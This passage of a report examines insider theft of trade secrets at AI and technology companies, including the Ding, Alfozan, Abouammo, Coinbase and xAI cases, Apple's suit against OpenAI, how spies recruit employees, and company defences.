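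The judge rejected every challenge to the theft convictions at this stage. Law360's *USA v. Ding* reports that in June he rejected a claim that prosecutors had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent. Two weeks later he refused to overturn the theft verdicts or order a new trial. He wrote of "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had intended to benefit himself and Zhisuan, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026).

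### Sentence, appeals and sanctions

Ding's lawyers asked for three months of home confinement and no restitution, although each theft count carried a possible ten years in prison. They argued that Google had suffered no actual loss and that prosecutors could not show he had intended to cause any financial harm, according to MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026).

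This kind of theft is often hard to punish because there is no measurable loss. Google still had its documents, and Zhisuan is defunct, so there were no lost sales to add up.

On 1 September 2026, Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year less one day in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. He thought a sentence without prison would be too light and, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, called the conduct a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property". He also ordered Ding to pay more than $189,000 in restitution, plus a fine. Mint gives the fine as $25,000, but *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) gives it as $2,500.

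The TSMC engineer Chen Li-ming was sentenced to ten years in prison for a comparable theft, though under a national security law. Ding's punishment also extends beyond prison. His lawyers said that he would never again hold a position of trust at a technology company and might have to leave the United States, where he had been a permanent resident since 2021. They argued that these consequences were enough to deter others. They might deter an engineer with a settled career in California, but probably not one who already plans to move abroad and start a company there.

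The Justice Department is appealing to reinstate the espionage convictions, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is also appealing his conviction.

On 19 October 2026 the US State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three firms linked to MiraclePlus. It said that Zhisuan had knowingly engaged in or benefited from significant theft of trade secrets, and that MiraclePlus had provided seed money in return for a stake. The indictment also describes an agreement, signed on 20 November 2023, to exchange 7% of Zhisuan for investment. MiraclePlus denies having invested, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*, and the signed agreement alone does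 not show that it paid. China's commerce ministry objected to the sanctions and said that China's AI achievements had nothing to do with stealing trade secrets. The executive branch imposes sanctions, so they don't add to what prosecutors proved in court about the Chinese state.

### Abdulrahman Alfozan and OpenAI

OpenAI hired Alfozan as an engineer in July 2025. Prosecutors allege that he installed a recording device in one of the company's conference rooms on about 28 September 2026. The device was discovered on 30 September, and he was arrested on 9 October. A court ordered him detained on 19 October, then on 24 November ordered him released on a $1 million bond. He has pleaded not guilty, and his trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027.

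The prosecution also says there are 540 recordings, including dozens of OpenAI meetings, and has pointed to contacts between Alfozan and a member of the Saudi royal family. If the claim about the meetings is right, the recording probably began before 28 September or took place in other rooms too, because one conference room could hardly hold dozens of meetings in two or three days. The conduct may therefore have gone unnoticed for longer than the time between the device's alleged installation and its discovery.

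The contacts with a Saudi royal are much weaker evidence. They may explain why prosecutors looked for a foreign connection, but they don't show that anyone asked for the recordings or received them. Prosecutors have said they know of no evidence of espionage, and they have charged Alfozan only with interception.

Under this charge, the prosecution doesn't have to show whom Alfozan meant to help, so it avoids the problem that undid the espionage counts against Ding. But the jury could convict him of intentionally recording other people's conversations without deciding why he did it or whether anyone else ever heard them, so a conviction might not answer the most important question for OpenAI. If the jury acquits him, the number of recordings will remain an allegation, and the prosecution will have failed to prove a crime.

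### The Pixel indictment

A federal indictment in February 2026 concerns the processors in Google's Pixel phones. Prosecutors accuse two sisters who had worked at Google, and the husband of one of them, of stealing trade secrets from Google and other technology companies and moving some of the material to Iran. According to prosecutors, Google's monitoring flagged one sister's activity in August 2023, Google cut off her access, and she then signed a statement denying that she had shared anything confidential outside the company.

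The allegations concern phone hardware, so this case has less to do with AI than Ding's. Prosecutors have charged trade secret theft and obstruction of justice. As in Alfozan's case, they have not charged economic espionage.

### What exposed the conduct

The two AI cases compare as follows, with Alfozan's column resting on allegations that no jury has yet heard.

| | Ding (Google) | Alfozan (OpenAI) |
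|---|---|---|
| Access used | Permission to read internal documents | Entry to the offices where staff held meetings |
| Material | More than 1,000 files | 540 recordings, according to prosecutors |
| Time to discovery | About 19 months from the first upload | About two days from the alleged installation of the device |
| What exposed it | An outsider's tip, followed by a search of the logs | The device itself |
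| Foreign state | Jury found intent to benefit China; judge overturned the finding; appeal pending | No such charge; prosecutors know of no evidence of espionage |
| Position in December 2026 | Convicted of seven thefts; both sides appealing | Awaiting trial |

Neither man needed more access than his job gave him, but they left different kinds of evidence, which partly explains why one was discovered sooner than the other. Anyone who sees a recorder in a room knows that something is wrong, while an upload is easy to miss in a log full of legitimate transfers. Google's logs were very useful for proving what Ding had done, but only after someone had given the company a reason to read them closely.

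Google's monitoring flagged Ding's last uploads and, according to prosecutors, the sister's activity in the Pixel case. In both cases, prosecutors say, an alert led to a signed assurance that was misleading. An insider who has been stealing has a strong incentive to sign, so such a statement is more useful as later evidence of dishonesty than as grounds for closing a case.

Ding also did much to expose himself. He gave a presentation on stage in Beijing, named Google in his slides and claimed to be one of fewer than ten people in the world who could build such a system. Eftimiades, who tracks Chinese economic espionage cases, said he had seen similar behaviour elsewhere but "not quite as blatantly". If an engineer had copied the same files and quietly used them at a new employer, there would have been no presentation for anyone to report.

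### Why the number of cases says little about how common theft is

A theft reaches a criminal court only if the company notices and reports it and prosecutors bring charges. Nobody has good estimates of how often each of these happens, so three prosecutions could be consistent with very different numbers of thefts. To illustrate with invented proportions, suppose that companies notice half of all thefts and report half of those, and that prosecutors charge half of the reported cases. One theft in eight would then lead to a prosecution, and three prosecutions would imply 24 thefts. If the proportions were instead a fifth, a quarter and a third, one theft in 60 would lead to a prosecution, and three prosecutions would imply 180 thefts.

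The Ding case shows how easily a theft can drop out at the first two stages. If nobody had passed on the news of his presentation, Google's records would have contained only a closed inquiry into 66 files and an engineer's resignation a few weeks later. A company that notices a theft may also prefer to settle it privately, because the defence can attack the value of its secrets at trial. Google's security staff also had to explain in open court why they had missed the uploads.

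Prosecutors are also selective. The Wire China says the first Trump administration's China Initiative, a programme against Chinese economic espionage, led to mostly failed prosecutions of academics of Chinese origin. The Biden administration ended it in 2022 but still wanted to pursue such espionage, and the Justice Department was looking for cases like a flagrant theft of critical technology from a major American company. If Chhabria's suspicion about the department's motives was correct, thefts linked to China are also more likely to reach court than similar thefts that benefit an American rival. The nationality of the defendants or beneficiaries in a handful of cases is therefore poor evidence of where the risk comes from.

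Even a case with an obvious state connection can end without a verdict. Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* reports that in July 2026 the Justice Department dropped economic espionage charges against Pangang Group, a Chinese state-owned company, and three subsidiaries after 15 years. It dropped them "with prejudice", which means it can't bring the same charges again.

None of this proves that there are many hidden thefts. There may be few cases because insider theft is rare. A rise in prosecutions over the next few years would also be hard to interpret, because it could come from more theft, better monitoring, or more attention from companies and prosecutors after Ding's conviction.

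## How are employees bribed, deceived or coerced?

Linwei Ding was already looking for work in China when he began copying Google's files, but other insiders have no plan to take anything until an outsider approaches them. The outsider may offer money, pose as a recruiter or friend, make threats, or combine these tactics. Outsiders can also get hired themselves under false names instead of persuading an employee.

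### Stages of recruitment

Intelligence services usually recruit people in stages. The recruiter first looks for someone who can reach the information, or who knows someone who can. Professional networking sites make this easy, because engineers list their employer, their team and often the systems they work on. The recruiter then finds an innocent-seeming reason to make contact, such as a conference or a job opening, and uses the early conversations to learn what the person wants, resents or fears.

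The recruiter's first requests are small. He might pay an AI researcher $500 to summarise some published papers, then praise the summary and ask what her colleagues think of the papers. He might then ask which of the published methods her own company has tried. She knows she shouldn't answer, but the question is only slightly different from the last one, and by now she likes him and has taken his money. If she answers, he can ask for documents and remind her what her employer would do if it found out.

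Moving slowly also carries a risk for the recruiter. The researcher could tell her employer about the $500 offer, since she has done nothing wrong at that point. Criminals who want a quick profit may skip the early stages and offer cash.

### Motives

Counterintelligence training often uses the acronym MICE (money, ideology, coercion and ego) to summarize why people betray an employer or a country. Money covers greed and debt. Ideology includes loyalty to another country, and at an AI company it could include a belief that the technology is too dangerous or too secret. Ego covers the pleasure of feeling important and resentment at being passed over.

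The list of motives is a useful reminder that sudden wealth isn't the only warning sign, but it describes people who know they are betraying someone. It doesn't fit a researcher who explains a method to a fake job recruiter and only wants to be hired. It also leaves out friendship, love and ordinary helpfulness. And it can make a motive look like a fixed trait of the insider, when the person recruiting them can give them a new motive.

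### Bribery at Twitter

The case of Ahmad Abouammo illustrates gradual recruitment well because the court record includes emails, bank transfers and logs of what he looked up. Abouammo, a US citizen, joined Twitter in 2013 to manage its relations with prominent users in the Middle East and North Africa. His Saudi contact was Bader Binasaker, a close adviser to Mohammed bin Salman, who is now the crown prince. The events in this table come from the Ninth Circuit's decision on Abouammo's appeal, *United States of America v. Ahmad Abouammo*, as published on FindLaw.

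| Stage | What happened |
|---|---|
| Meeting | In June 2014 Abouammo arranges a tour of Twitter's San Francisco office for Saudi entrepreneurs and meets Binasaker. |
| Ordinary favours | Binasaker asks for help getting the prince's account verified. An employee of the prince's foundation asks Abouammo to deal with an impostor's account. |
| Gift | In London in December 2014, Binasaker gives him a luxury watch, which Abouammo later tries to sell for $42,000. They discuss an anonymous account that accuses the royal family of corruption. |
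| Improper access | Binasaker emails him a dossier on the account. Abouammo repeatedly opens its private details, which include an email address and a phone number. |
| Payment | In February 2015 Binasaker wires $100,000 to a Lebanese bank account in the name of Abouammo's father. He sends two more payments of $100,000 after Abouammo leaves Twitter that May. |

The early favours, such as an office tour and a request for verification, were close to Abouammo's normal work. Saudi Arabia had half of Twitter's users in the region, and the company saw the country as important for its growth, so it had good reason to want him on friendly terms with people like Binasaker. Abouammo was open with colleagues about his relationship with the royal family's team, and nobody at Twitter had an obvious reason to worry about these favours.

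The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Twitter Employee Sentenced to 42 Months in Federal Prison* says that Twitter required employees to report gifts from people who had business with the company. If Abouammo had promptly reported the watch he was given, Twitter could have stepped in before he did much damage. But a gift rule relies on the recipient's honesty. When FBI agents interviewed Abouammo in 2018, he described the watch as cheap and worth about $500. He also emailed them an invoice for consulting work, which he had created while they waited downstairs.

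Abouammo admitted opening the critic's account but denied passing on any private information. Investigators never recovered his encrypted messages to Binasaker. The trial judge acknowledged that there was no direct evidence that Abouammo had passed on what he found, but considered the circumstantial evidence significant. In August 2022 a jury convicted Abouammo on six counts, including acting as an unregistered agent of a foreign government, and acquitted him on five. The judge sentenced him to 42 months in prison.

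The Ninth Circuit upheld Abouammo's convictions but set aside his sentence. In June 2026 the Supreme Court overturned the conviction for falsifying the invoice, because prosecutors had tried him in California for something he did in Seattle. *US Supreme Court overturns ex-Twitter employee's obstruction conviction in Saudi spy case* (Raymond, 2026) reports that the ruling left his other convictions in place and that he had left prison in June 2025.

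Prosecutors could also use the foreign-agent charge against AI company staff. They must show that the defendant agreed to act in the United States under the direction or control of a foreign government or official, and did so without notifying the Attorney General. The maximum sentence is ten years, and the information doesn't have to be a trade secret. Abouammo argued that Binasaker held no public office, but the Ninth Circuit found strong evidence that Binasaker was acting for the Saudi state and that Abouammo knew it. In Ding's case, the judge found no such connection to the Chinese state at the time of the copying. When a recruiter asks for specific information and pays for it, the requests and payments are evidence of whom the insider was helping.

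A recruiter who wins over one employee can also get a trusted introduction to others, even after that employee has left. Abouammo introduced Binasaker to a colleague, Ali Alzabarah, who repeatedly opened the same critic's account after meeting Binasaker in May 2015. After Twitter questioned him about this, Alzabarah fled to Saudi Arabia with his family and took a job at the prince's foundation. He has not stood trial.

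### Bribery at Coinbase

Criminals used cash to bribe overseas customer support agents for Coinbase, a large American cryptocurrency exchange. The agents copied customers' names, addresses, account data and images of identity documents, according to Claims Journal's *Coinbase Says Bribed Workers Leaked Data to Hacker Seeking $20 Million* (2025). The criminals planned to pose as Coinbase and persuade customers to hand over their money. Some of the agents worked for TaskUs, an outsourcing company.

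The copying went back to December 2024. Security Boulevard's *Coinbase Says Breach May Cost $400 Million, Issues $20 Million Bounty* (2025) reports that executives learned of the breach around 11 May 2025, when the attackers contacted them. The attackers demanded $20 million to keep quiet. Coinbase refused and offered the same amount as a reward for information leading to their arrest and conviction.

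The Block's *Coinbase reveals 69,461 users affected in December 2024 data heist* (2025) takes its count of victims from a filing with the state of Maine. Coinbase's early estimate of the cost, which it said could change, was $180 million to $400 million including customer reimbursements, or roughly $2,600 to $5,800 for each person affected.

The agents needed only the tools they used to answer customers' questions, not access to Coinbase's source code or its most sensitive systems. An AI company that gives outside support staff access to users' accounts or conversations faces the same risk, however well it guards its model weights.

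### Has anyone bribed an AI company's employee?

No court has publicly found that an outsider bribed an employee of a frontier AI developer. Rongshu offered Ding a salary and shares, but the jury convicted him of stealing trade secrets, not of taking a bribe. Prosecutors have pointed to Abdulrahman Alfozan's contacts with a Saudi royal, but they haven't charged him with taking money.

High pay may make employees harder to bribe. Suppose a researcher and a support contractor each think there is a one in ten chance that the company will catch them taking a bribe. If caught, the researcher would lose $5 million in shares and the contractor would lose $10,000 in wages, so the expected cost of taking the bribe is $500,000 for the researcher and $1,000 for the contractor. These figures are invented and leave out prison and conscience, and many people would refuse any sum. But the example suggests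 why a criminal would start with contractors if they have access to what the criminal wants.

A state that wants an AI company's training methods might offer a researcher a bribe. Even $500,000 is small compared with the hundreds of millions of dollars that early knowledge of a rival's methods could save on a large training run. Employees whose shares have made them rich may be easier to recruit through flattery, friendship or their beliefs than through money.

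### Recruiters, consultants and new friends

A fake recruiter can collect technical information without asking for anything that sounds secret. Interviewers normally ask candidates to describe a difficult problem and how they solved it, and a candidate who wants the job has good reason to answer in detail. Interviewers can also reasonably ask what the candidate tried that didn't work, and an AI company employee's answer could reveal failed experiments that cost millions of dollars.

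Paid consulting calls carry a similar risk. Legitimate firms connect investors with industry specialists for an hourly fee, so an invitation to discuss trends in AI training isn't suspicious in itself. But the specialist may know only the intermediary and be unable to check who is paying for the call. Within an hour, the questions can move from published research to the employer's plans.

Start-up founders can give away secrets while looking for investment. The US National Counterintelligence and Security Center has warned start-ups to be careful with international pitch competitions backed by Chinese investors, according to TechSpot's *Seduction is the new spyware*. These events often require founders to share intellectual property and personal information, and the people who receive it may have no intention of investing.

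Specialists quoted by TechSpot also describe romantic approaches. James Mulvenon of Pamir Consulting said he was receiving many sophisticated LinkedIn requests from the same type of young Chinese woman. A former counterintelligence official described agents marrying their targets and having children with them, and called this "so prevalent". Neither gave figures. An unexpected LinkedIn request could also come from an ordinary fraudster or someone who just wants to make contact. Treating young Chinese women as suspects would mostly harm innocent people.

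### What OpenAI tells its staff

OpenAI uses stories about such approaches to train its employees. In one, described in the Wall Street Journal report that Mint published in October 2026, a spy befriends an OpenAI employee who is at a San Francisco playground with a child. The spy regularly brings a child too, and asks about the employee's work while making small talk.

This is a training scenario, and the Journal doesn't report that it happened to anyone at OpenAI. The company also warns staff that outsiders might offer them money, listen to them in cafes or try to seduce them, but the Journal doesn't report any such cases there either. OpenAI also tells a story about a US diplomat in Russia. Spies sent a blonde woman to his hotel room with champagne, and when he turned her down, they sent a red-haired woman and then a young man. Anthropic and Google have given their staff similar warnings.

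The playground story is probably more useful to most employees than the hotel story. Few people need training to suspect a stranger who arrives with champagne, but parents at a playground often ask each other about work, and almost all of them are harmless. An employee can't treat every friendly parent as a spy, but can notice when someone keeps returning to the same technical subject.

OpenAI also tells staff not to wear its logo outside the office and to use screen protectors on public transport. These precautions make employees harder to identify in public, but do little against a recruiter who has already found them online.

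### Romance and the Nvidia allegations

Romantic relationships have led people to give away secrets. Rai's *From Nvidia to Micron* describes the case of Benjamin Bishop, a former US Army officer who worked as a contractor for the US military command in the Pacific. He met a 27-year-old Chinese woman at a conference in Hawaii, began a relationship with her and allegedly shared classified information about military planning with her. He pleaded guilty to passing classified information to someone not authorised to have it and to keeping classified documents. His guilt didn't depend on whether she worked for an intelligence service. In 2014 he was sentenced to 87 months in prison.

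The most prominent current allegation in the AI industry concerns Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. In October 2026 the New York Times reported that he had been in a relationship with Alice Huang (no relation), and that US authorities had concluded she was a Chinese intelligence asset. She was an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia's chips and that US investigators suspect of helping China get chips it isn't allowed to buy. Reuters could not verify the claims, according to The Korea Times' *What we know about Nvidia's probe into CEO Jensen Huang* (2026), and China denies them.

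Huang resigned on 12 November, and Nvidia's board reinstated him later that month at President Trump's urging. On 3 December he told a Senate committee that he had had sex with Alice Huang but had not known her to be a spy and did not believe he had given her sensitive information (The Korea Times, *US senators grill Nvidia CEO over affair with alleged Chinese spy*, 2026). He also said he had not told Nvidia's board or the government about the relationship (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026).

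No one has charged Huang with a crime. Anonymous sources in The Korea Times' *US Justice Dept did not open probe into Huang before reinstatement* (2026) said that investigations of Megaspeed and another Nvidia customer had found no evidence that he acted for China or knowingly transferred sensitive technology. This is limited reassurance, because those investigations were about the customers. The Justice Department had not formally investigated Huang before his reinstatement, and there had been no counterintelligence investigation of him. CBS News' *A look at the investigations involving Nvidia, Jensen Huang and Megaspeed* describes separate inquiries by Congress and California's attorney general.

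Even if Alice Huang did work for Chinese intelligence, that would not prove she obtained any secrets. Rai notes that a spy may instead use a relationship to influence business decisions or secure introductions, and a search for leaked files would reveal neither. Huang says Nvidia never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed would divert them to China and has found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled any.

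### Blackmail and pressure on relatives

A blackmailer needs something the target wants to hide, such as an affair, a debt or an earlier leak. A hidden recorder could pick up personal secrets as well as technical ones, and Randy Watt, who runs a security assessment firm, told the Wall Street Journal that people who spy on companies may be looking for both.

A government can also pressure employees through relatives who live under its control, without finding an embarrassing secret or making an explicit threat. An official might visit an engineer's parents, ask about their son's career in California and mention that he could be more helpful to his country. Axios says one threat to AI developers is employees whose authoritarian home governments have pressured them into spying, but it gives no example.

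There is very little public evidence of coercion at AI companies. Among the technology cases here, the Twitter case comes closest to coercion. Abouammo told the FBI that "mounting pressure" from his Saudi contacts was one reason he left the company, and that Binasaker was unhappy about his decision. But he lied to the agents about other things in the same interview, and he kept accepting money from Binasaker after leaving. He may have both wanted the money and felt pressured, but nothing in the court's account suggests that anyone threatened him or his family.

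The lack of cases doesn't show that coercion is rare, because victims have strong reasons to keep quiet. Reporting a threat could endanger their relatives, and they might lose their jobs. But many AI researchers have family in China or other countries with authoritarian governments, and this alone is not evidence that anyone has threatened them. Abouammo and Bishop were not foreign nationals working in the United States, so a company that watched only its foreign staff would have missed both.

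### Employees with false identities

North Korea has directed many of its IT workers to seek remote jobs at foreign companies, mainly to earn money for its heavily sanctioned government. A worker applies under the identity of a real person, often an American, using stolen or borrowed documents. He may use a stand-in or AI tools to get through a video interview. The company then mails a laptop to a US address, where an accomplice plugs it in and installs software that lets the worker control it from abroad. He then appears to the employer to be logging in from an American home.

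Accomplices may keep dozens of these machines running in one house, an arrangement investigators call a laptop farm. They also help move the wages overseas. American prosecutors have convicted people in the United States for this help, but the workers usually cannot be arrested.

The usual signs of recruitment are missing because nobody has to persuade the employee. The worker may even do the job well, since his aim is to earn the wages. But he has the same access as any other employee in the role, and he can copy data or demand a ransom if the company dismisses him. For an AI company, a remote engineer with access to training code would be a much more serious threat than one who maintains a public website.

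### Defences

Making reporting easy is the best defence against gradual recruitment, because the early approaches are harmless to admit. An employee should be able to tell the security team about an odd consulting offer in a few minutes, without having to decide whether it came from a spy. The company would learn much more from several reports about the same recruiter than from any single one. It also has to avoid punishing people who report, for example by quietly taking them off interesting projects.

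Deciding what to promise someone who has already made a mistake is harder. If a company dismisses everyone who admits to taking a fee or answering a question they shouldn't have, the recruiter's threat of exposure becomes more powerful. But if it forgives everything, an insider who fears discovery can confess to a small part of what he did and keep his job. A reasonable compromise is to promise that nobody will suffer for promptly reporting a contact or a gift, and to treat early confession as a strong reason for leniency, without promising immunity for handing over secrets.

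Reporting rules also have to cover executives, who have the most influence and may have nobody above them to question them. A chief executive could tell an independent director about gifts and close relationships with customers or suppliers. The company would only need to know about relationships that might affect its business or its secrets, and wouldn't have to judge anyone's private life.

Warnings probably work best when they name a specific person. Rai reports that the FBI warned Congressman Eric Swalwell in 2015 about Christine Fang, whom US intelligence suspected of working for China, and that he then cut off contact with her. The FBI also gave Nvidia's leadership at least two briefings on Chinese espionage tactics. It is unclear whether these mentioned Alice Huang or whether Jensen Huang attended, and listeners could easily fail to connect a general talk about tactics to a friend.

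Training is less effective against bribery, because someone who takes cash for customer records already knows it is wrong. Companies can reduce the temptation by limiting how many records each support agent can open, and can give contractors the same warnings and reporting line as employees. Companies also need to check for false identities before hiring and watch for simple signs, such as several new employees asking for their laptops to be sent to the same address.

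Coercion is the hardest to defend against because a company can't protect an employee's parents in another country. It can put the employee in touch with the FBI and agree with the bureau on what the employee should say to the person making the threats. It may also need to restrict the employee's access for a while. This protects the company, and it also protects the employee, who can truthfully say they no longer have what that person wants. But if colleagues see the restriction as a punishment, the next employee who is threatened may not report it.

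## What do departing staff take, and what leaks through carelessness?

Moving to a competitor gives AI company staff both an opportunity and a reason to take something, even though most of them have had no contact with spies and taken no bribes. They usually keep their badge, laptop and accounts until their last day, and the threat of dismissal does little to deter someone who is already leaving. They may think of the files they wrote as their own and want them for reference, and their new employer hired them partly for what they know.

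Employees also know they are leaving before their employer does. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, accuses a former engineer of copying its files three days before he resigned. Monitoring that began when he gave notice would have started too late to catch the alleged copying.

A company can at least shorten the time between notice and departure. The Straits Times' *‘LOL, I found out I can access the network storage’* describes two departures that Apple handled differently. Tang Tan, who had overseen the design of the iPhone, told his bosses in late 2023 that he was leaving, and Apple let him stay until February 2024 to manage the handover. When OpenAI hired Apple's smart glasses chief, Paul Meade, in June 2026, Apple quickly made him leave. A fast exit limits what someone can copy after giving notice, but it sacrifices the handover and doesn't recover anything copied earlier.

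### Skill and secrets

US law lets employees take their skills to a new job but not their old employer's trade secrets, even memorised ones. The examples in this table are invented, and a court could disagree about the middle ones.

| What a researcher brings | May she use it at a rival? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A knack for finding out why a training run has become unstable | Yes | It is a general skill, even though she learned it at work. |
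| A method that her old employer described in a paper | Yes | It is no longer secret. |
| The exact mix of training data that worked best | Probably not | It is valuable because rivals don't know it. |
| The knowledge that a promising idea failed at full scale | Disputable | It could save a rival the cost of the experiment, but she can't forget it. |
| A folder of her own experiment notes | No, if they contain secrets | Writing them doesn't make her the owner of the secrets. |

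Failed experiments show how hard the line is to follow. Suppose her old employer spent $5 million discovering that an idea doesn't work, and her new team proposes the same idea. She may be disclosing a secret if she tells them, but they may waste the same amount if she doesn't. Even a lack of enthusiasm could give them a hint. Her new employer could keep her away from closely related decisions for a few months, but it probably hired her to help with them.

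Employment contracts can make it harder for staff to tell what knowledge they may use or share after leaving. Under xAI's agreement with its staff, any non-public information that a competitor could use to xAI's disadvantage is confidential. This is broader than the legal definition of a trade secret, and a cautious engineer might think she could hardly discuss her work.

Copied files are much easier to argue about in court than what someone remembers, because logs can record when a file was copied and an examiner can search a laptop for it. The main disputes between AI companies are therefore mostly about files, and may give a misleading picture of how secrets spread.

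### xAI's case against Xuechen Li

xAI sued Li on 28 August 2025. According to xAI's *Complaint* (2025), he was one of its first 20 or so engineers, helped train its chatbot Grok and had access to components from every part of its technology. He sold about $7 million of his xAI shares that summer and received the last of the money on 25 July. xAI alleges that on the same day he copied confidential files from his work laptop to storage he controlled, after renaming and compressing them, and that he deleted his browser history and system logs. He had already accepted a job at OpenAI. He resigned on 28 July and signed a leaving certificate on 1 August.

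The share sales may matter, because they left Li with less to lose. But employees also sell shares for ordinary reasons, so the timing alone isn't evidence of theft.

xAI says that Li admitted the taking in meetings with his lawyer present and in a handwritten note. It also says he later authorised a search of his devices and accounts after changing the password to an important one, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says*. If the note says what xAI claims, it would be strong evidence. However, The Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI Dismissed By US Judge* reports that Li has denied wrongdoing.

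On 2 September 2025, Judge Rita Lin found that xAI's evidence justified a temporary restraining order, which is an emergency measure to prevent harm until a fuller hearing. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) required Li to:

- hand over his personal devices and online accounts for up to 14 days, so that examiners could find and delete xAI's information;
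- list every place where he had stored that information;
- stay out of generative AI work at OpenAI or any other competitor, and not discuss the subject with their staff, until xAI confirmed that all of its information in his possession was gone.

The order was due to expire on 7 October 2025 unless the court extended it, and it did not decide whether Li had stolen anything. Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) reports that Li's lawyer conceded at the hearing that the judge would issue an order, but worried that parts of it could force Li to incriminate himself. Judge Lin allowed him to raise that objection.

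The ban on generative AI work depended on files, and once they were deleted, Li could start work with everything he remembered. This made it compatible with the rule that a judge can't keep someone out of a job merely because of what they know. But xAI had to confirm the deletion, which gave it some control over how long Li waited, and it could have used that to delay a competitor's new engineer. OpenAI says Li never joined the company.

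### xAI's case against OpenAI

In September 2025 xAI also sued OpenAI, accusing it of hiring xAI's engineers to get its secrets. According to *XAI Files Amended Complaint Against OpenAI* (Tishler, 2025), xAI said those secrets included Grok's source code and training processes, methods for dividing work among processors, the cabling and cooling of data centres, and supplier prices.

xAI's case rested mainly on Li and another engineer, Jimmy Fraiture. It alleged that an OpenAI recruiter sent Li a link to online storage, and that he uploaded source code to his own cloud account the next day. In OpenAI's *Motion to Dismiss, or in the Alternative, to Strike* (2025), the company answered that the link led to paperwork about pay and benefits, and pointed out that xAI never claimed Li had sent the code to OpenAI. Fraiture did join OpenAI. But xAI itself alleged that he had deleted the code from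 his personal device before he started there, during garden leave, when an employer pays someone who is leaving to stay away from work.

Judge Lin dismissed the case in February 2026 but allowed xAI to refile. "Notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself," she wrote, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses xAI Trade-Secrets Suit Against Rival OpenAI for Now* (2026). She dismissed the revised complaint on 15 June, this time without permission to refile. She concluded that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to reveal anything, or that its engineers knew he might have done so, Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports. She also held that asking a new hire about past work isn't the same as encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026).

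At this stage a judge normally assumes that the factual allegations are true and asks whether they would be enough to support the claim. The ruling therefore means that xAI hadn't given enough reason to hold OpenAI responsible even if Li or Fraiture did copy something, and it doesn't clear either of them of copying.

xAI's lawyers had a reasonable complaint about this. They argued that they couldn't have evidence of OpenAI urging the engineers to take code until the companies exchanged documents, according to Daily Journal's *xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI dismissed with leave to amend*. A company can search its own logs for what an employee took, but it can't see what happened at the new employer. The opposite rule would have its own problem, though. If copying by one employee were enough to open a competitor's internal records, any company that lost an engineer could use a lawsuit to look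 at its rival's work.

### Apple's case against OpenAI

Apple sued OpenAI on 10 July 2026, along with io Products, the device start-up that OpenAI had bought for about $6.5 billion, and two former Apple employees, Tang Tan and Chang Liu. Tan is now OpenAI's hardware chief. Liu worked on iPhone hardware before moving to OpenAI. The dispute concerns consumer hardware, such as battery technology, metal finishes and manufacturing, not AI models.

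Apple alleges that Liu kept a company laptop and found that a software bug still let him into Apple's file servers. He told a friend who still worked there, Alyssa Peng, that this was "so funny", and Apple says she helped him get more information before joining OpenAI herself in April. *Apple Says Ex-Worker Took 33 Files, Wiped Mac For OpenAI* (Moreno, 2026) reports Apple's later claim that a former engineer downloaded at least 33 confidential files after leaving and wiped an Apple computer before returning it. People often erase personal data from a work laptop, but this can also destroy evidence that would have cleared them.

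The claims about Tan and OpenAI's recruiting are more serious for OpenAI. Apple says OpenAI encouraged candidates to study confidential material before their interviews and to bring hardware parts and prototypes to "show-and-tell" sessions. It also says former colleagues told candidates which information to take and how to avoid Apple's security checks, according to Infobae's *Un juez ordenó a OpenAI entregarle a Apple sus registros de contratación* (2026). If Apple can prove this, it will have the evidence of the new employer's own conduct that xAI lacked.

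OpenAI denies wanting or needing Apple's secrets and says Apple is presenting ordinary job interviews as theft. According to Freedom Bunker's *Judge “Highly Likely” To Grant Apple Injunction* (2026), OpenAI also says that current Apple employees had asked Liu to help them find material for their own work, and that Tan had told his team not to use other companies' confidential information. The requests for help could explain why Liu logged in, but they would explain 33 downloads less convincingly. In August, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that Apple had failed to show it owned "a protectable trade secret", according to Reuters' *OpenAI Seeks Dismissal of Apple's Trade Secrets Lawsuit* (2026). It withdrew that request in November without giving a reason.

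In October Judge Edward Davila gave Apple early access to some of the evidence. *Apple-OpenAI, il giudice ordina di consegnare chat e prove sui segreti commerciali* (2026) reports that he saw a real danger of evidence disappearing. OpenAI had to hand over its interview guides, technical presentations about candidates' work, forensic copies of devices and Liu's messages with Peng. Davila refused early access to OpenAI's research on metal finishes, power management and batteries. He also found Apple's definition of "Apple Originated Information" too amorphous and told Apple to narrow it if it wanted to try again. A vague definition could cover not only secrets but also skills that engineers are free to use.

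Apple's forensic expert concluded that Liu used a file containing trade secrets in March 2026, but OpenAI's expert found no evidence of the kind of use Apple alleges.

At a hearing on 14 October, Judge Davila said he was "highly likely" to ban OpenAI from using the disputed information until trial. OpenAI then promised not to use it and agreed to collect forensic copies of 14 employees' devices. The Straits Times' *OpenAI vows not to use trade secrets allegedly taken from Apple* describes the promise as voluntary but enforceable by the judge. Apple has since said that the court ordered OpenAI to stop using the information. The difference between an enforceable promise and an order is small in practice. Neither the promise nor the judge's remark is a finding that OpenAI stole anything.

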